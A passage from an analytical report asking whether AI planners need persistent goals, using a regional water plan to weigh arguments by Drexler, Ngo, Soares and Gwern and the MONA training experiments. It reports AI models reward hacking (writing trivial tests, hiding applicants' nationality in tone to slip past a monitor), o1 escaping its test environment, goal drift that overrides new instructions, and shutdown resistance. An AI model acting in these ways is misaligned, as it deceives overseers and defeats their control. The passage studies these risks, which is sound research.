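These tasks were much shorter than a thirty-year plan, however, and a persistent goal might help only over years of revisions. None of these studies made the comparison needed to test that, between two planners with identical files, one that pursued the region's water security continuously and one that started afresh with each commission.

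## Does reasoning across fields require goals that outlast the task?

Without an experiment of that kind, the case for persistent goals rests on arguments. *Position Paper* (2025), on what people should expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), makes one of the strongest claims. It argues that powerful general agents will necessarily need autonomy, self-motivation and lifelong learning, even if their makers only want them to serve people. If "general agent" just means something with those attributes, the claim is true by definition and doesn't help the region decide whether it can commission a water plan. For that, the region needs to know whether planning across fields includes any job that a system can't do if its goal ends when it delivers the plan.

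### The overseer

Ngo thought that combining AI services was such a job. In *Comments on CAIS*, he supposes that developers have already built many bounded and effective services. Something he calls an overseer must still combine them for each new task. It would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning ability. Ngo thinks it would probably also need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it would have the means to achieve them, since some combination of services would be good at almost any complex task.

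The definition of a service allows broad understanding and skilled planning, so only the long episodes conflict with it. But monitoring a plan for thirty years doesn't require a thirty-year episode. The water authority could commission a planning run every January, and the average delay before a planner considered a new court ruling would be six months. If a small service checked the court's records every night and commissioned a new run whenever something relevant changed, the average delay would fall to half a day.

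Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services. He thought the dispute would then depend on how well those services could compete with a unified system, which is the indivisibility objection again. That follows if developers divide the overseer by subject, but they could divide its work by date instead. Each run could then still consider all five fields together, and the only drawback would be the handover between runs, which is where the relay players had trouble.

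Together, the runs would pursue the region's water security for thirty years, although no single run would. The lasting goal would be in the commission, which the authority can rewrite. This protection could fail if each run drafted the commission for the next, because small changes in wording could add up over thirty runs to a goal that nobody chose.

### Knowing the world without a goal

The overseer's broad understanding is unavoidable. Richens and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, an internal representation of how the world works that it uses to predict and infer. They also proved that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices.

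Suppose, for example, that rain refills a reservoir each winter with probability *p*, independently of other years, and a tester wants to find out what an agent's behaviour implies about *p*. The tester gives the agent a goal, which it meets if it presses a green button and the reservoir refills in more than *r* of the next *n* winters, or if it presses a red button and the reservoir refills in *r* or fewer. A perfect agent presses the button whose condition is more likely.

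The tester repeats this with *r* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and notes where the agent switches from green to red. The switch comes at the median number of refills, which is always within one of *np*. Dividing by *n* gives *p* to within 1/*n*, so with 100 winters the estimate is within one percentage point. With a single winter, the tester would learn only whether *p* is above a half. An agent that can fall 10% short of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.1) could press the wrong button only when each condition has between about a 47% and a 53% chance of being met, so the estimate would be only a little less precise.

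The converse doesn't hold, because a system can have a world model without having a goal. Suppose someone wrote down, for every state of the region and every possible action, the probabilities of what would happen next. That table would be a complete world model, but it wouldn't rank any outcome above another. It would do nothing until someone added a goal and a way of searching for actions. Someone could use the same table to keep the taps running or to empty the reservoir.

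The theorem also doesn't require a lasting goal. It assumes an agent that accepts whatever goal the tester gives it, and the tester in the example gives it a slightly different one each time. An agent that pursued its own aim instead wouldn't satisfy the assumption.

The theorem does rule out one safeguard, keeping the planner ignorant, because a planner can't be competent across hydrology, finance, law, population and politics without knowing how they work.

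### Soares's dilemma

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks a component with that much understanding would itself be dangerous. In a July 2022 survey of research plans, he wrote that when people split AI into services, either the parts miss the heart of intelligence and are irrelevant, or one part contains so much general intelligence that "you have a whole alignment problem (hard parts and all) in there". The alignment problem is how to get a capable system to pursue what people intend.

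Soares wrote those words in reply to an "Imaginary Eric" who proposes siloed services, each helping with a fragment of some difficult challenge. He warns that his imagined speakers aren't the real people and that he has probably misunderstood some of their proposals. Drexler's actual position is different. His open agency model allows arbitrarily capable systems in any role, and he argues in his newsletter essay *The Resource Frame* that smarter systems are better in every role. The possibility that services would be too weak to matter therefore doesn't apply to his proposal, but the other possibility does.

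Soares's argument depends on what he calls the sharp left turn, a point at which a system's abilities start to extend to many new areas while the aims it learned in training do not. He thinks nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system directed at any one aim, even one much simpler than running a water supply, such as answering questions truthfully. The same problem would apply to the instruction "write a water plan and stop".

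A commission describes what the client wants, but training determines what the system pursues, and the two may differ. This is a serious worry, but it applies to any design that includes a very capable system, whether or not anyone has divided the work, and it doesn't show that planning requires a persistent goal.

A commenter from ARC, an alignment research group, replied that talk of such a turn isn't very helpful until someone describes what it would look like and why it would make particular methods fail. ARC writes down specific ways a system's abilities might grow and asks whether a given method would still work. Another possible answer is to accept that one part will be extremely capable and give it a formal specification, so that a separate program can check its results. That could work for a circuit or a bridge, but it would be much harder for the water plan, because nobody could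 write down in advance everything people in the region would object to.

Soares describes the services model as an attempt to avoid the hard problem, and says he is glad that some people are trying this. His main objection to a related proposal by Drexler is that unified systems would become uncontrollable before people and limited AI components could make the world safe. This objection is about timing and doesn't depend on services being unable to plan.

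Ngo had proposed a milder version in 2019, arguing that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a competitive system. The experiments with AI teams fit this trade-off better than a choice between two extremes, since dividing a short question lowered performance by only three or four percentage points.

### Getting past obstacles

Soares made a different argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). AI systems at the time were bad at long projects and didn't seem to have many desires, and he considered these more or less the same fact. Long projects run into unexpected obstacles, so a system that completes one has to find a way around each obstacle and then return to the same target. If it does this reliably, he says it "wants" the target in the behaviourist sense, whatever is happening inside it.

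Soares illustrates wanting with a blender, an example he credits to Yudkowsky. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares thinks wanting in this sense comes in degrees, and that a strong chess program already wants checkmate to some extent.

The link has some experimental support. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests for qualities such as persistence and adaptability, which its authors expected to underlie success on long tasks. Scores on one adaptability test correlated with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems, at *r* = 0.95, and three other tests correlated with it above 0.8. These results are preliminary, and high correlations are not surprising because newer models tend to improve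 at many things at once. A software problem ends when the system submits its solution, so the tests are evidence about persistence within a task.

Soares's definition of wanting doesn't mention time. If a court rules out the planner's preferred reservoir and the planner builds a new plan around pipe repairs, it wants a good plan in his sense. It could want this until Friday and then stop, just as a chess program wants checkmate until the game ends.

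*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of a book Soares co-wrote, claims that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It mentions that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and that another OpenAI model thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to keep programs out. Both models were still trying to finish the task they had been given. The o1 example shows a system exceeding its authority, which is dangerous, but neither example shows a system continuing after its task was over.

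By Soares's definition, the water authority, its files and its yearly planning runs would together want a secure water supply, because they would keep working towards it through droughts and lawsuits. People set up water authorities for that purpose, so this isn't a problem in itself. Soares warns that a system good at removing obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. Between runs, the region could end the series by not commissioning another run, and no planner would be active to resist. During a run, the region would still depend on the limits on the planner's time and authority to prevent resistance.

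Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target a system needs to do well on long tasks may not be the one its developers had in mind. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals and friends, and later invented birth control. Similarly, developers who reward good water plans might get a planner whose aims merely happened to produce good plans during training.

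Separate runs give much less protection against a bias that they all share. Suppose training leaves the planner with a slight preference for large construction projects. The operator runs the same fixed copy every year, so every run will have that preference. Over thirty years, the plans will push the region towards dams, even though the runs don't communicate and no run has any memory of the others. The effect on the region is similar to that of a persistent goal, although no run has one.

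A later reviewer of Soares's essay accepted that the ability and the wanting go together, and listed three ways this might still turn out well. A system might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to put that ahead of the project when the two conflict. Its wants might take a form that wouldn't lead it to turn on its operators in unfamiliar situations. Or people could decline to build systems that complete long projects on their own. The services model relies mostly on the third, which has its own drawbacks.

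### Choosing what to look up

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons why those drawbacks might be too great. The essay replies to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky noted that software such as Google Maps calculates the best action and displays it, whereas an agent would carry it out. Programmers can usually separate these steps, so he expected advanced AI could remain a tool. Drexler's model separates planning from acting in much the same way.

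Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If human review takes half the time a trading program needs to make a decision, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast. This argument is strong in trading and in war, but it matters much less for a plan that a region revises once a year.

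The argument about intelligence is more relevant to integration. Gwern claims that a system that can choose what to look up, what to compute and when to stop will reason better than one that can't. Suppose a hydrologist needs to find, to within a metre, where the groundwater turns from salty to fresh along a one-kilometre line running inland. Picking all the drilling sites in advance would take about 1,000 wells, but if the hydrologist drills in the middle, sees which half contains the boundary and repeats, it will take ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites a general result of this kind from machine learning, that in a simple problem with a permitted error of ε, letting the learner choose its examples reduces the number needed from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

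Choosing a drilling site is an action, so Gwern counts the better reasoner as an agent. The essay also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always just give its answer and take no other action. Gwern notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to do nothing.

This seems right, but Gwern uses "agent" very broadly. The term includes attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others, so modern translation systems are already agents in this sense. The choices Gwern discusses would need quite different limits if the region's planner made them.

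| What the system chooses | Example from the water plan | Limit that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs to weigh and how long to compute | Rereading a clause about farmers' rights | Computing budget and deadline |
| Which outside records to consult | Searching the court's files | Access to tools |
| Which measurements to take | Deciding where to drill | Permission to spend money and use land |
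| Which examples to train on | Studying the plans of other dry regions | Separation of training from use |
| Which actions to try in order to see what happens | Raising prices in one town | A human decision |

None of these choices needs a goal that lasts beyond the plan, but Gwern's argument causes the most trouble for the last two. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, and it became superhuman only by playing against itself and exploring positions that the records didn't contain. Gwern adds that experts avoid the most catastrophic mistakes, so a system that learns only from expert records sees few of them and may behave strangely when it meets one. A region can't try out thousands of water plans, so its planner will have to learn from simulations and from other regions, and it may do worse than an agent that could experiment freely.

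### What a question is worth

Decision theory has a measure called value of information, which helps to show when an inquiry needs a lasting goal. Let *V* be the value of the region's plan, *a* the choice the planner makes, and *x* the answer to some question. The value of learning *x* is

E[max over *a* of E(*V* given *a* and *x*)] − max over *a* of E(*V* given *a*),

where E means the average over what the planner doesn't know. This is the average value of choosing after hearing the answer, minus the value of the best choice without it.

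Suppose the region can either build a reservoir or repair its pipes. The repairs are worth 6. The reservoir is worth 10 if a court lets the region flood some farms and 0 if it doesn't, and each ruling is equally likely. Without more information, the reservoir is worth 5 on average, so the planner chooses the repairs and gets 6. If it could learn the ruling first, it would get 10 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 8. That is 2 more than it gets without knowing, so the planner should pay up to 2 to learn the ruling first.

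Now suppose faster population growth would add 3 to the value of either plan. Knowing the growth rate would not change the choice, so a better forecast of it is worth nothing.

A planner that follows this rule will behave like a curious person. It will pursue the court case, ask the lawyers further questions and leave the population forecast alone. It will also look for connections between fields, because it is valuable to learn, for example, that a legal ruling changes the hydrologist's recommendation. The goal of producing a good plan by the deadline is enough to create this curiosity. After the deadline there is no choice left to improve, so further information has no value to the planner. The rule can't be used to value a question that nobody has thought of, but a persistent goal wouldn't solve that problem either.

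A persistent goal does matter when information is useful beyond the current task. Suppose a network of monitoring wells costs 3 and would improve this plan and each of its next two revisions by 2. A planner whose goal covers only this plan won't recommend the wells, because 2 is less than 3. A system that pursued the region's water security for decades would count the full 6 and build them. It would also have a reason to stay running, since it would lose the later gains if someone switched it off. The first planner has some reason to avoid interruption before it finishes, but none afterwards.

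The region can avoid this loss by telling the planner to count the benefits to later revisions. The planner will then recommend the wells, the authority can build them, and the run can end as usual. A planner can take account of the distant future because its client cares about it, just as an architect can design a building to last a century.

*Tools want to become agents* describes how the best plan for using a client's resources may involve using the AI itself, since the AI is one of those resources. For example, the planner might recommend that the region put it in permanent charge of the water supply, because it could then respond faster than it can when run once a year. It could recommend this without any wish to stay in operation, because the plan scores well on the criteria in the commission. If the council accepted, the region would have a persistent agent anyway. The client could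 forbid such plans, and this recommendation would at least be visible in the document, whereas a preference for dams might not be.

### What developers select for

None of this settles whether developers will produce systems with lasting goals. Drexler discusses that question mainly in *The Resource Frame*, which he published in November 2025 as *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* and revised and renamed in January 2026. He admits in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that the original title leaves out important qualifications.

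Drexler notes that every intelligence we know of evolved. Organisms that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so the abilities of those that remain developed in the service of survival and reproduction. Developers instead select a model's parameters, architecture and training procedure by how well the model does its tasks, and its own survival isn't part of the objective. He therefore expects AI systems to have "responsive agency" by default, meaning they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role.

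He agrees that complex tasks will make it useful for systems to keep world models, skills and understanding from one context to the next, but he argues that this doesn't require a lasting self. His example is fleet learning, in which many copies of a system share what they learn in use and all receive the updated parameters. Knowledge accumulates even though no individual copy lasts. This is a good answer to the claim that a planner must live through the region's droughts to learn from them. However, fleet learning could spread an unwanted preference to every copy as easily as it spreads knowledge.

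*The Selfish Machine* attributes a similar argument about evolution to Zador and LeCun (2019) and notes that one common reply is instrumental convergence, which applies however a system acquired its goals. Drexler answers that instrumental convergence assumes a system that acts on final goals, which a responsive system need not do. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which are the same in every context, from the narrow targets of digital systems. He points out that language models will sit idle forever if nobody asks them anything. That is evidence about how a run starts, but it doesn't show what the system pursues once it is running.

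Drexler compares AI with domestic animals, which people bred to be useful. But dogs still have the hunger and fear of their wild ancestors, so the comparison also supports the other side. Language models have an inheritance too, since they learn from text by people who wanted to survive and gain power. Drexler accepts this and lists other ways goal-directed behaviour could arise, including reinforcement learning, architectures that maintain goals, and companies that use AI to maximise profit. He thinks these would be easier for developers to address than built-in drives, because each depends on particular conditions.

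He also argues that he needs only one design that remains bounded, while his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI will become dangerously autonomous. This is a good reply to *Position Paper*, which claims that self-motivation is necessary. It is a weaker reply to Ngo, who made a claim about which systems people will build. Ngo expects unified agents to be more efficient, and he thinks researchers will favour them because people are used to thinking about individuals with goals. He also notes that many researchers expect to reach superhuman AI by letting agents interact fairly freely with simulated worlds. The region could use such an agent as a planner and give it a deadline, but the agent would have learned its habits in training that had no deadlines.

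## Can a planner look far ahead without pursuing long-term goals of its own?

The region's planner needs a world model that can predict decades ahead, but a world model alone doesn't give it a goal. Whether the planner also learns to steer the region towards some outcome of its own depends largely on its training, especially on whether developers reward early choices for their much later effects.

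Myopic training, which never rewards a step for its later consequences, can still produce behaviour that is coherent over many steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that language models learn by predicting one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Developers might therefore be able to use myopic training and still get a planner that thinks ahead.

### Two ways to reward a step

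In reinforcement learning, developers let a system act, score the results, and adjust the system so that it more often does what scored well. Let *r*(*t*) be the reward for step *t* of an episode with *T* steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the system to choose, at each step, the action that maximises

*r*(*t*) + E[γ*r*(*t* + 1) + γ²*r*(*t* + 2) + … + γ^(*T* − *t*)*r*(*T*)],

where E is the average over what might happen next and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An early step gets credit for everything that follows it.

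MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, replaces the later rewards with somebody's judgement. The system learns to maximise

*r*(*t*) + *A*(*t*),

where *A*(*t*) is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer looks ahead, but may not use what actually happened afterwards.

Suppose the region's planner first lists the droughts that its plan must survive, then writes the plan. An overseer scores the list, and the plan's score is the share of the listed droughts that it survives. If the planner lists severe droughts, the list scores 0.9 and the plan survives 60% of them, for a total of 1.5. If it lists mild ones, the list scores only 0.7, because the overseer partly notices how mild they are, but the plan survives them all, for a total of 1.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning with γ = 1 trains the first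 step on the total, so it teaches the planner to list mild droughts. MONA uses the same scores but trains the first step only on the list's score, so it teaches the planner to list severe ones.

Listing mild droughts is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. It takes two steps, and neither would raise the reward alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives a system an incentive to influence every later state and reward in the episode, whereas MONA removes the incentive to influence anything beyond the current step.

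A system trained with MONA still gains from influencing the overseer's current judgement, for instance by making a weak step sound promising. Drexler proposes scoring advice as if the client had already accepted it, but that wouldn't help here because the system can inflate the score directly.

Christiano proposed a similar idea, approval-directed agents, in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a copy of his essay on an explanatory website, gives the motive: the goals of machines as smart as people might shape the future as much as people's own goals do. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action *a* that maximises *V*(*a*), the extent to which its human operator would consider *a* a good action "upon reflection". Christiano contrasts this with writing down a utility function *U* and building an agent to maximise it. For the water plan, *U* would have to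 rank whole futures of the region, while *V* only has to rank the planner's possible next actions.

MONA turns a version of this idea into a training method. Its approval is weaker than Christiano's *V* because it reflects the overseer's actual judgement, which may differ from the one they would reach after long reflection.

### Cheating that needs two steps

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks, each designed so that one step could set up a reward hack at a later step. They gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards and changed only how many earlier steps got credit for each reward.

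In the first task, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then the program itself. Another model scored the tests for being correct, but not for covering the problem well, and the program's score was the share of those tests it passed. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model had learned to cheat. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorts. Models trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests, across ten runs of each method. The setting is rather artificial, because the researchers had prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

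The second task is closer to the water plan because its two calls are linked only by a written record. A model read a loan application and summarised it without the applicant's nationality. The same model then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only the summary, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Correct decisions scored 1 and wrong ones −1, so the best possible average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

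MONA reached roughly that score, and ordinary training went above it. The monitor's penalties were close to zero for both. When only the nationality on an application was changed, the MONA-trained model's decisions hardly changed, but the ordinarily trained model did much worse. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally but added doubts when describing an English teacher's identical finances, and the second call rejected the English teacher.

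So two short calls and a readable record don't guarantee that a person can see what passes between the calls. The model hid information because the first call got credit for the second call's result. The monitor wasn't the cause, since in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality and it still hid the information in its tone.

In the third task, set in a small grid world, a system should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. It can earn more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the contrast using the original experiment's released data, then tested MONA with a less perfect overseer.

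| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The ideal approval came from a program that already knew how to do the task properly. Heath replaced it with two simple models that estimated, from examples, how likely an action was to lead to intended or hacked behaviour. The system then stopped cheating but mostly failed at the task. Its training was several hundred times shorter, so the gap in performance may shrink with more training, and most configurations had only one run. Heath notes that a system that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a learned overseer stops a capable planner from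 cheating.

### What the overseer can't foresee

MONA's main drawback is that it discards good strategies whose merits the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. They think such a move would be difficult, perhaps impossible, for a system trained with MONA to learn. Similarly, a water planner might discover that the region should nearly empty its reservoir every autumn, because the winter floods refill it and the empty space protects the town downstream. If the overseeing engineers consider this reckless, MONA will train the planner not to recommend it.

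The planner can nevertheless do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for a step, *A*(*t*), is the value of the resulting position if an expert then took over and finished the job. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a planner trained perfectly on this approval does at least as well as the expert from every starting point. At each step it picks the best action assuming the expert will do the rest, then does the same at the next step. If the approval is perfectly accurate, the planner does as well as any system could.

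If an overseer looks only ten years ahead, a planner that learns from the overseer's approval would act as if it had the same limit. Suppose the region can buy land for a future reservoir for 4, and there is a 50% chance that owning it will save 12 in year 20. The purchase is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. But this overseer sees only a loss of 4 and disapproves, so the planner learns not to buy the land, however well it can predict year 20. The planner's long-range predictions help the region only if someone who approves its steps cares about the distant future and can follow its reasoning.

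Basing approval on outcomes brings back the problem. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the outcome as approval. The trained model went back to conveying nationality through tone because the frozen copy responded to it. Similarly, if a region trained its planner by running each draft through a simulator and rewarding the simulated result, the planner could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, such as an assumption that farmers never sue.

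Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of compromises. At the safe end, the overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the job personally. At the other end, the overseer waits for the real outcome, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. They expect the best choice will often be near the safe end, where the overseer predicts how useful a step will be without watching what follows. Developers can also give a step credit for results a few steps later, which usually makes a system more capable and gives it more opportunity to cheat.

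MONA's protection also depends on the size of a step. If developers treat a whole day of planning as one step and approve only the finished plan, any hack within that day is a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but there are more of them. The researchers do not claim that MONA guarantees good behaviour. A model might bring a habit from earlier training, or plan in ways that its rewards never encouraged, a concern they credit to Ngo. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the agents of the time, which they considered too weak to need it.

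### Three sessions and a written record

Suppose the water authority commissions a plan now, a revision in year 10 and another in year 20. The planner produces each one in a separate episode, after reading the authority's commission, the latest measurements and a written record of earlier decisions and the reasons for them. The region uses 100 million litres a day and can supply 110 million litres a day in a dry year.

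| Session | What the planner learns | What it recommends | What it adds to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Demand should grow by 1% a year, to 135 by year 30 | Repair pipes to gain 10; buy a reservoir site but don't build yet | Supply of 120 runs short in about year 18 if growth is 1%; check growth first |
| Year 10 | Demand is only 105, so growth was 0.5% a year | Don't build; keep the site | Demand should reach 116 by year 30, within the supply of 120 |
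| Year 20 | The council wants 15 left in the river for fish | Build a small reservoir on the site | Supply would otherwise be 105, or 11 short by year 30 |

The best decision in the first session depends on what happens in years after that session has ended. The planner has to recognize that buying the site now keeps a choice open, but it can leave that choice to others. The second session needs the reason for the purchase, because a planner that read only "site bought for reservoir" might build a reservoir that nobody needed. The year-20 plan protects fish because the council asked for that, and no earlier session had that aim.

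All this assumes that developers trained each session on approval given at the time. If they instead rewarded the first session for how well the third plan turned out, the first session would have a reason to write its record in a way that raised that score. It could make a pessimistic forecast so that later plans looked successful by comparison. The loan task suggests that the authority might not notice this even if it read the whole record.

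### Is the purpose in the model, the record or the client?

The design leaves the region's long-term purpose to the client, but a language model might take its purpose from the record instead. One way to test this is to change the commission but not the record, and see which one the planner follows. Studies of goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned objective over time, have done something similar.

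Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. In one setting, the models' main goal was to cut the fund's emissions, but they first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a target. The longer this phase lasted, the more the models kept pursuing profit afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the main goal after 16 steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64, a history of more than 90,000 tokens. Models were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

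The drift seems to come more from the example set by the models' earlier behaviour than from the length of the history. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with filler of equal length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the models' past replies with repeated nonsense, drift grew with the number of such replies. They call this only suggestive, since most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

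Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025, which held to a profit goal for 30 steps despite messages urging them to put the environment first. The researchers then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown almost no drift of their own, continued GPT-4o mini's drift and usually made it worse. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. For the water authority, this means that a good planner could start to drift if it takes over the files of one that has drifted.

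In a second test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then directly rewrote the client's original instructions to favour low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons at length before answering switched well. The researchers don't know whether the models that failed to switch overlooked the new instructions or disregarded them, but in either case the old transcript determined what these models pursued.

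In a similar test, some models recognised a change of goal but followed it incompletely, putting new money into the right shares without selling the old ones. A planner in year 20 might spend its new budget on the river while leaving an old pumping contract in force. Clearer instructions sometimes helped. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow its goal fully at first, but did so consistently once the prompt stated that its budget included shares the fund already held. The council should therefore state in its commission that earlier commitments are open to revision.

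These models are no longer the latest, and the researchers note that results varied widely between settings. Both studies also used long transcripts of past actions, whereas the region's planner would start each session with a fresh context and a shorter record. That difference probably helps if models imitate the behaviour they see. But a list of past decisions is still a pattern they could imitate, and neither study tested one. The authority could reduce the risk by letting planners write down measurements, commitments and reasons, while keeping the objectives in a separate document that only the council can edit.

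### Small steps in one direction

Even if every session follows its commission, a chain of short-sighted calls can steer towards one outcome. Suppose the overseer has a measure Φ of how secure the region's water is and approves each step according to how much it raises Φ. Over *n* steps, the approvals add up to

[Φ(1) − Φ(0)] + [Φ(2) − Φ(1)] + … + [Φ(*n*) − Φ(*n* − 1)] = Φ(*n*) − Φ(0).

The middle terms cancel, so the chain as a whole gets credit for the region's final state, although each step learned only from its own gain. This is the desired result if Φ is right. An observer who saw only the plans might not be able to tell the chain from a single agent pursuing water security for thirty years.

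A persistent agent and a chain of steps would respond differently if somebody tried to change course. The agent would have a reason to protect its goal. A step in the chain gains nothing from what later steps do, so it would have no such reason unless the overseer had approved of steps that kept the planner in charge. The council can't revise that approval in year 20, because it shaped the model during training. The council can only write a new commission, which works only if the model has learned to follow the commission over the record.

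The chain can also end at a plan that nobody would have approved. Suppose the overseer accepts any yearly rise of up to 5% in the construction budget, because each rise looks harmless next to the previous plan. After 30 yearly sessions, the budget could be 4.3 times its original size. Separate runs might share a slight bias towards construction, which would be enough to cause this. An overseer who also compared every draft with the first plan would notice the growth much sooner, but would then have to judge whether the region had changed enough to justify it.

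The authority could test for this by occasionally commissioning two plans from the same measurements and objectives, giving only one planner the record. If the plans differ, the record caused at least part of the difference, and officials can check whether it supplied useful facts or just inclined the planner to continue the earlier course. The test wouldn't reveal a bias from training, because both plans would share it. To detect that, the authority would need a planner from a different developer, preferably one whose overseers had different blind spots.

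## How well do AI systems combine findings from different fields on commission?

A planner that starts from scratch with each commission has to do all its cross-field reasoning within one run. Researchers have worked on bounded ways of doing this since 1986, and companies now sell AI services that take a question and return a researched report. Experts have graded some of these reports, which gives evidence of both how well the services reason and how much they read.

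### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, saw that specialists in separate fields can publish two halves of a discovery without anyone reading both. He called the result "undiscovered public knowledge", according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*. His method, now called literature-based discovery, is to look for two bodies of literature with no articles in common. If one links A to B and the other links B to C, then A may be linked to C.

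In Swanson's first case, A was Raynaud's syndrome, in which the blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too much, usually in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on software for biomedical discovery, describes the steps. He searched for the syndrome and found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red cells. He then searched the literature on blood, leaving out titles that mentioned Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that Swanson compared the titles by hand and found a similar link through platelet clumping. He proposed fish oil as a treatment.

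*EpiphaNet* describes the connection as therapeutically useful. Swanson's inference couldn't have established that, because the benefit to patients depends on the size of the effect, which only a trial can measure. The inference also doesn't show whether thick blood causes the syndrome or results from it. If it is a result, thinning the blood might do nothing for the patient's fingers.

The method is also poor at choosing among its proposals. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* started from Raynaud's syndrome and ranked every candidate by the number of links it shared with the syndrome. Fish oil ranked 1,025th, and 1,512th under a more elaborate measure. The paper notes that Swanson hadn't searched in this open-ended way, so he probably did much of the selecting using his own judgement.

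For the region's water plan, the method could have found the tree-ring evidence that the hydrologist had never heard of, since one literature links river shortages to drought and another links drought to ring width. It couldn't determine how large the reservoir should be, because a chain from A to C leaves out the other fields that affect the answer.

### From a question to a report

Current research services read articles as well as matching their terms. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a minimal version with three actions: searching the web, fetching a page and stopping. Given a client's question, the system runs a search, which returns a list of titles, addresses and short extracts, and picks pages to read in full. It adds these pages to its evidence and uses what it has read to decide what to search for next. When it stops,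 it writes a report based on the question and the evidence. Some products, such as Anthropic's research system, divide the searching among several agents.

This closely fits the definition of a service, because the question is the whole objective and the system can choose to stop. Operators can set the other limits from outside. In *DeepWeb-Bench*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave each system 30 minutes and 200 tool uses per task, in a session isolated from every other task. The tools could search and read, so the system had very little authority to change anything.

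*Benchmarking and Error Analysis* judges a report on whether its sources support it, whether it reconciles them, and whether it covers the question. A report could do well on all three even if every conclusion in it was already in its sources. A planner needs to find the sources, report them correctly, and draw a conclusion that none of them contains, and services do some of these jobs much better than others.

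### Finding the sources

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI tools could find sources on a topic whose full literature the researchers already knew. One of them had led a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe, based on 102 articles. In July and August 2026, they asked five AI tools to find every article that used the phrase "Spanish plume". The best tool found 42, the worst found seven, and all five together found 57.

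Most of the shortfall came from limited access to articles. When the researchers logged in to their university library and repeated the search, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, found 82 articles instead of 42, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. Logging in also got the agents past websites that had blocked them, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the library's subscriptions and how much from avoiding the blocks. The agents still missed some articles that exist online only as scanned images, which a text search can't match.

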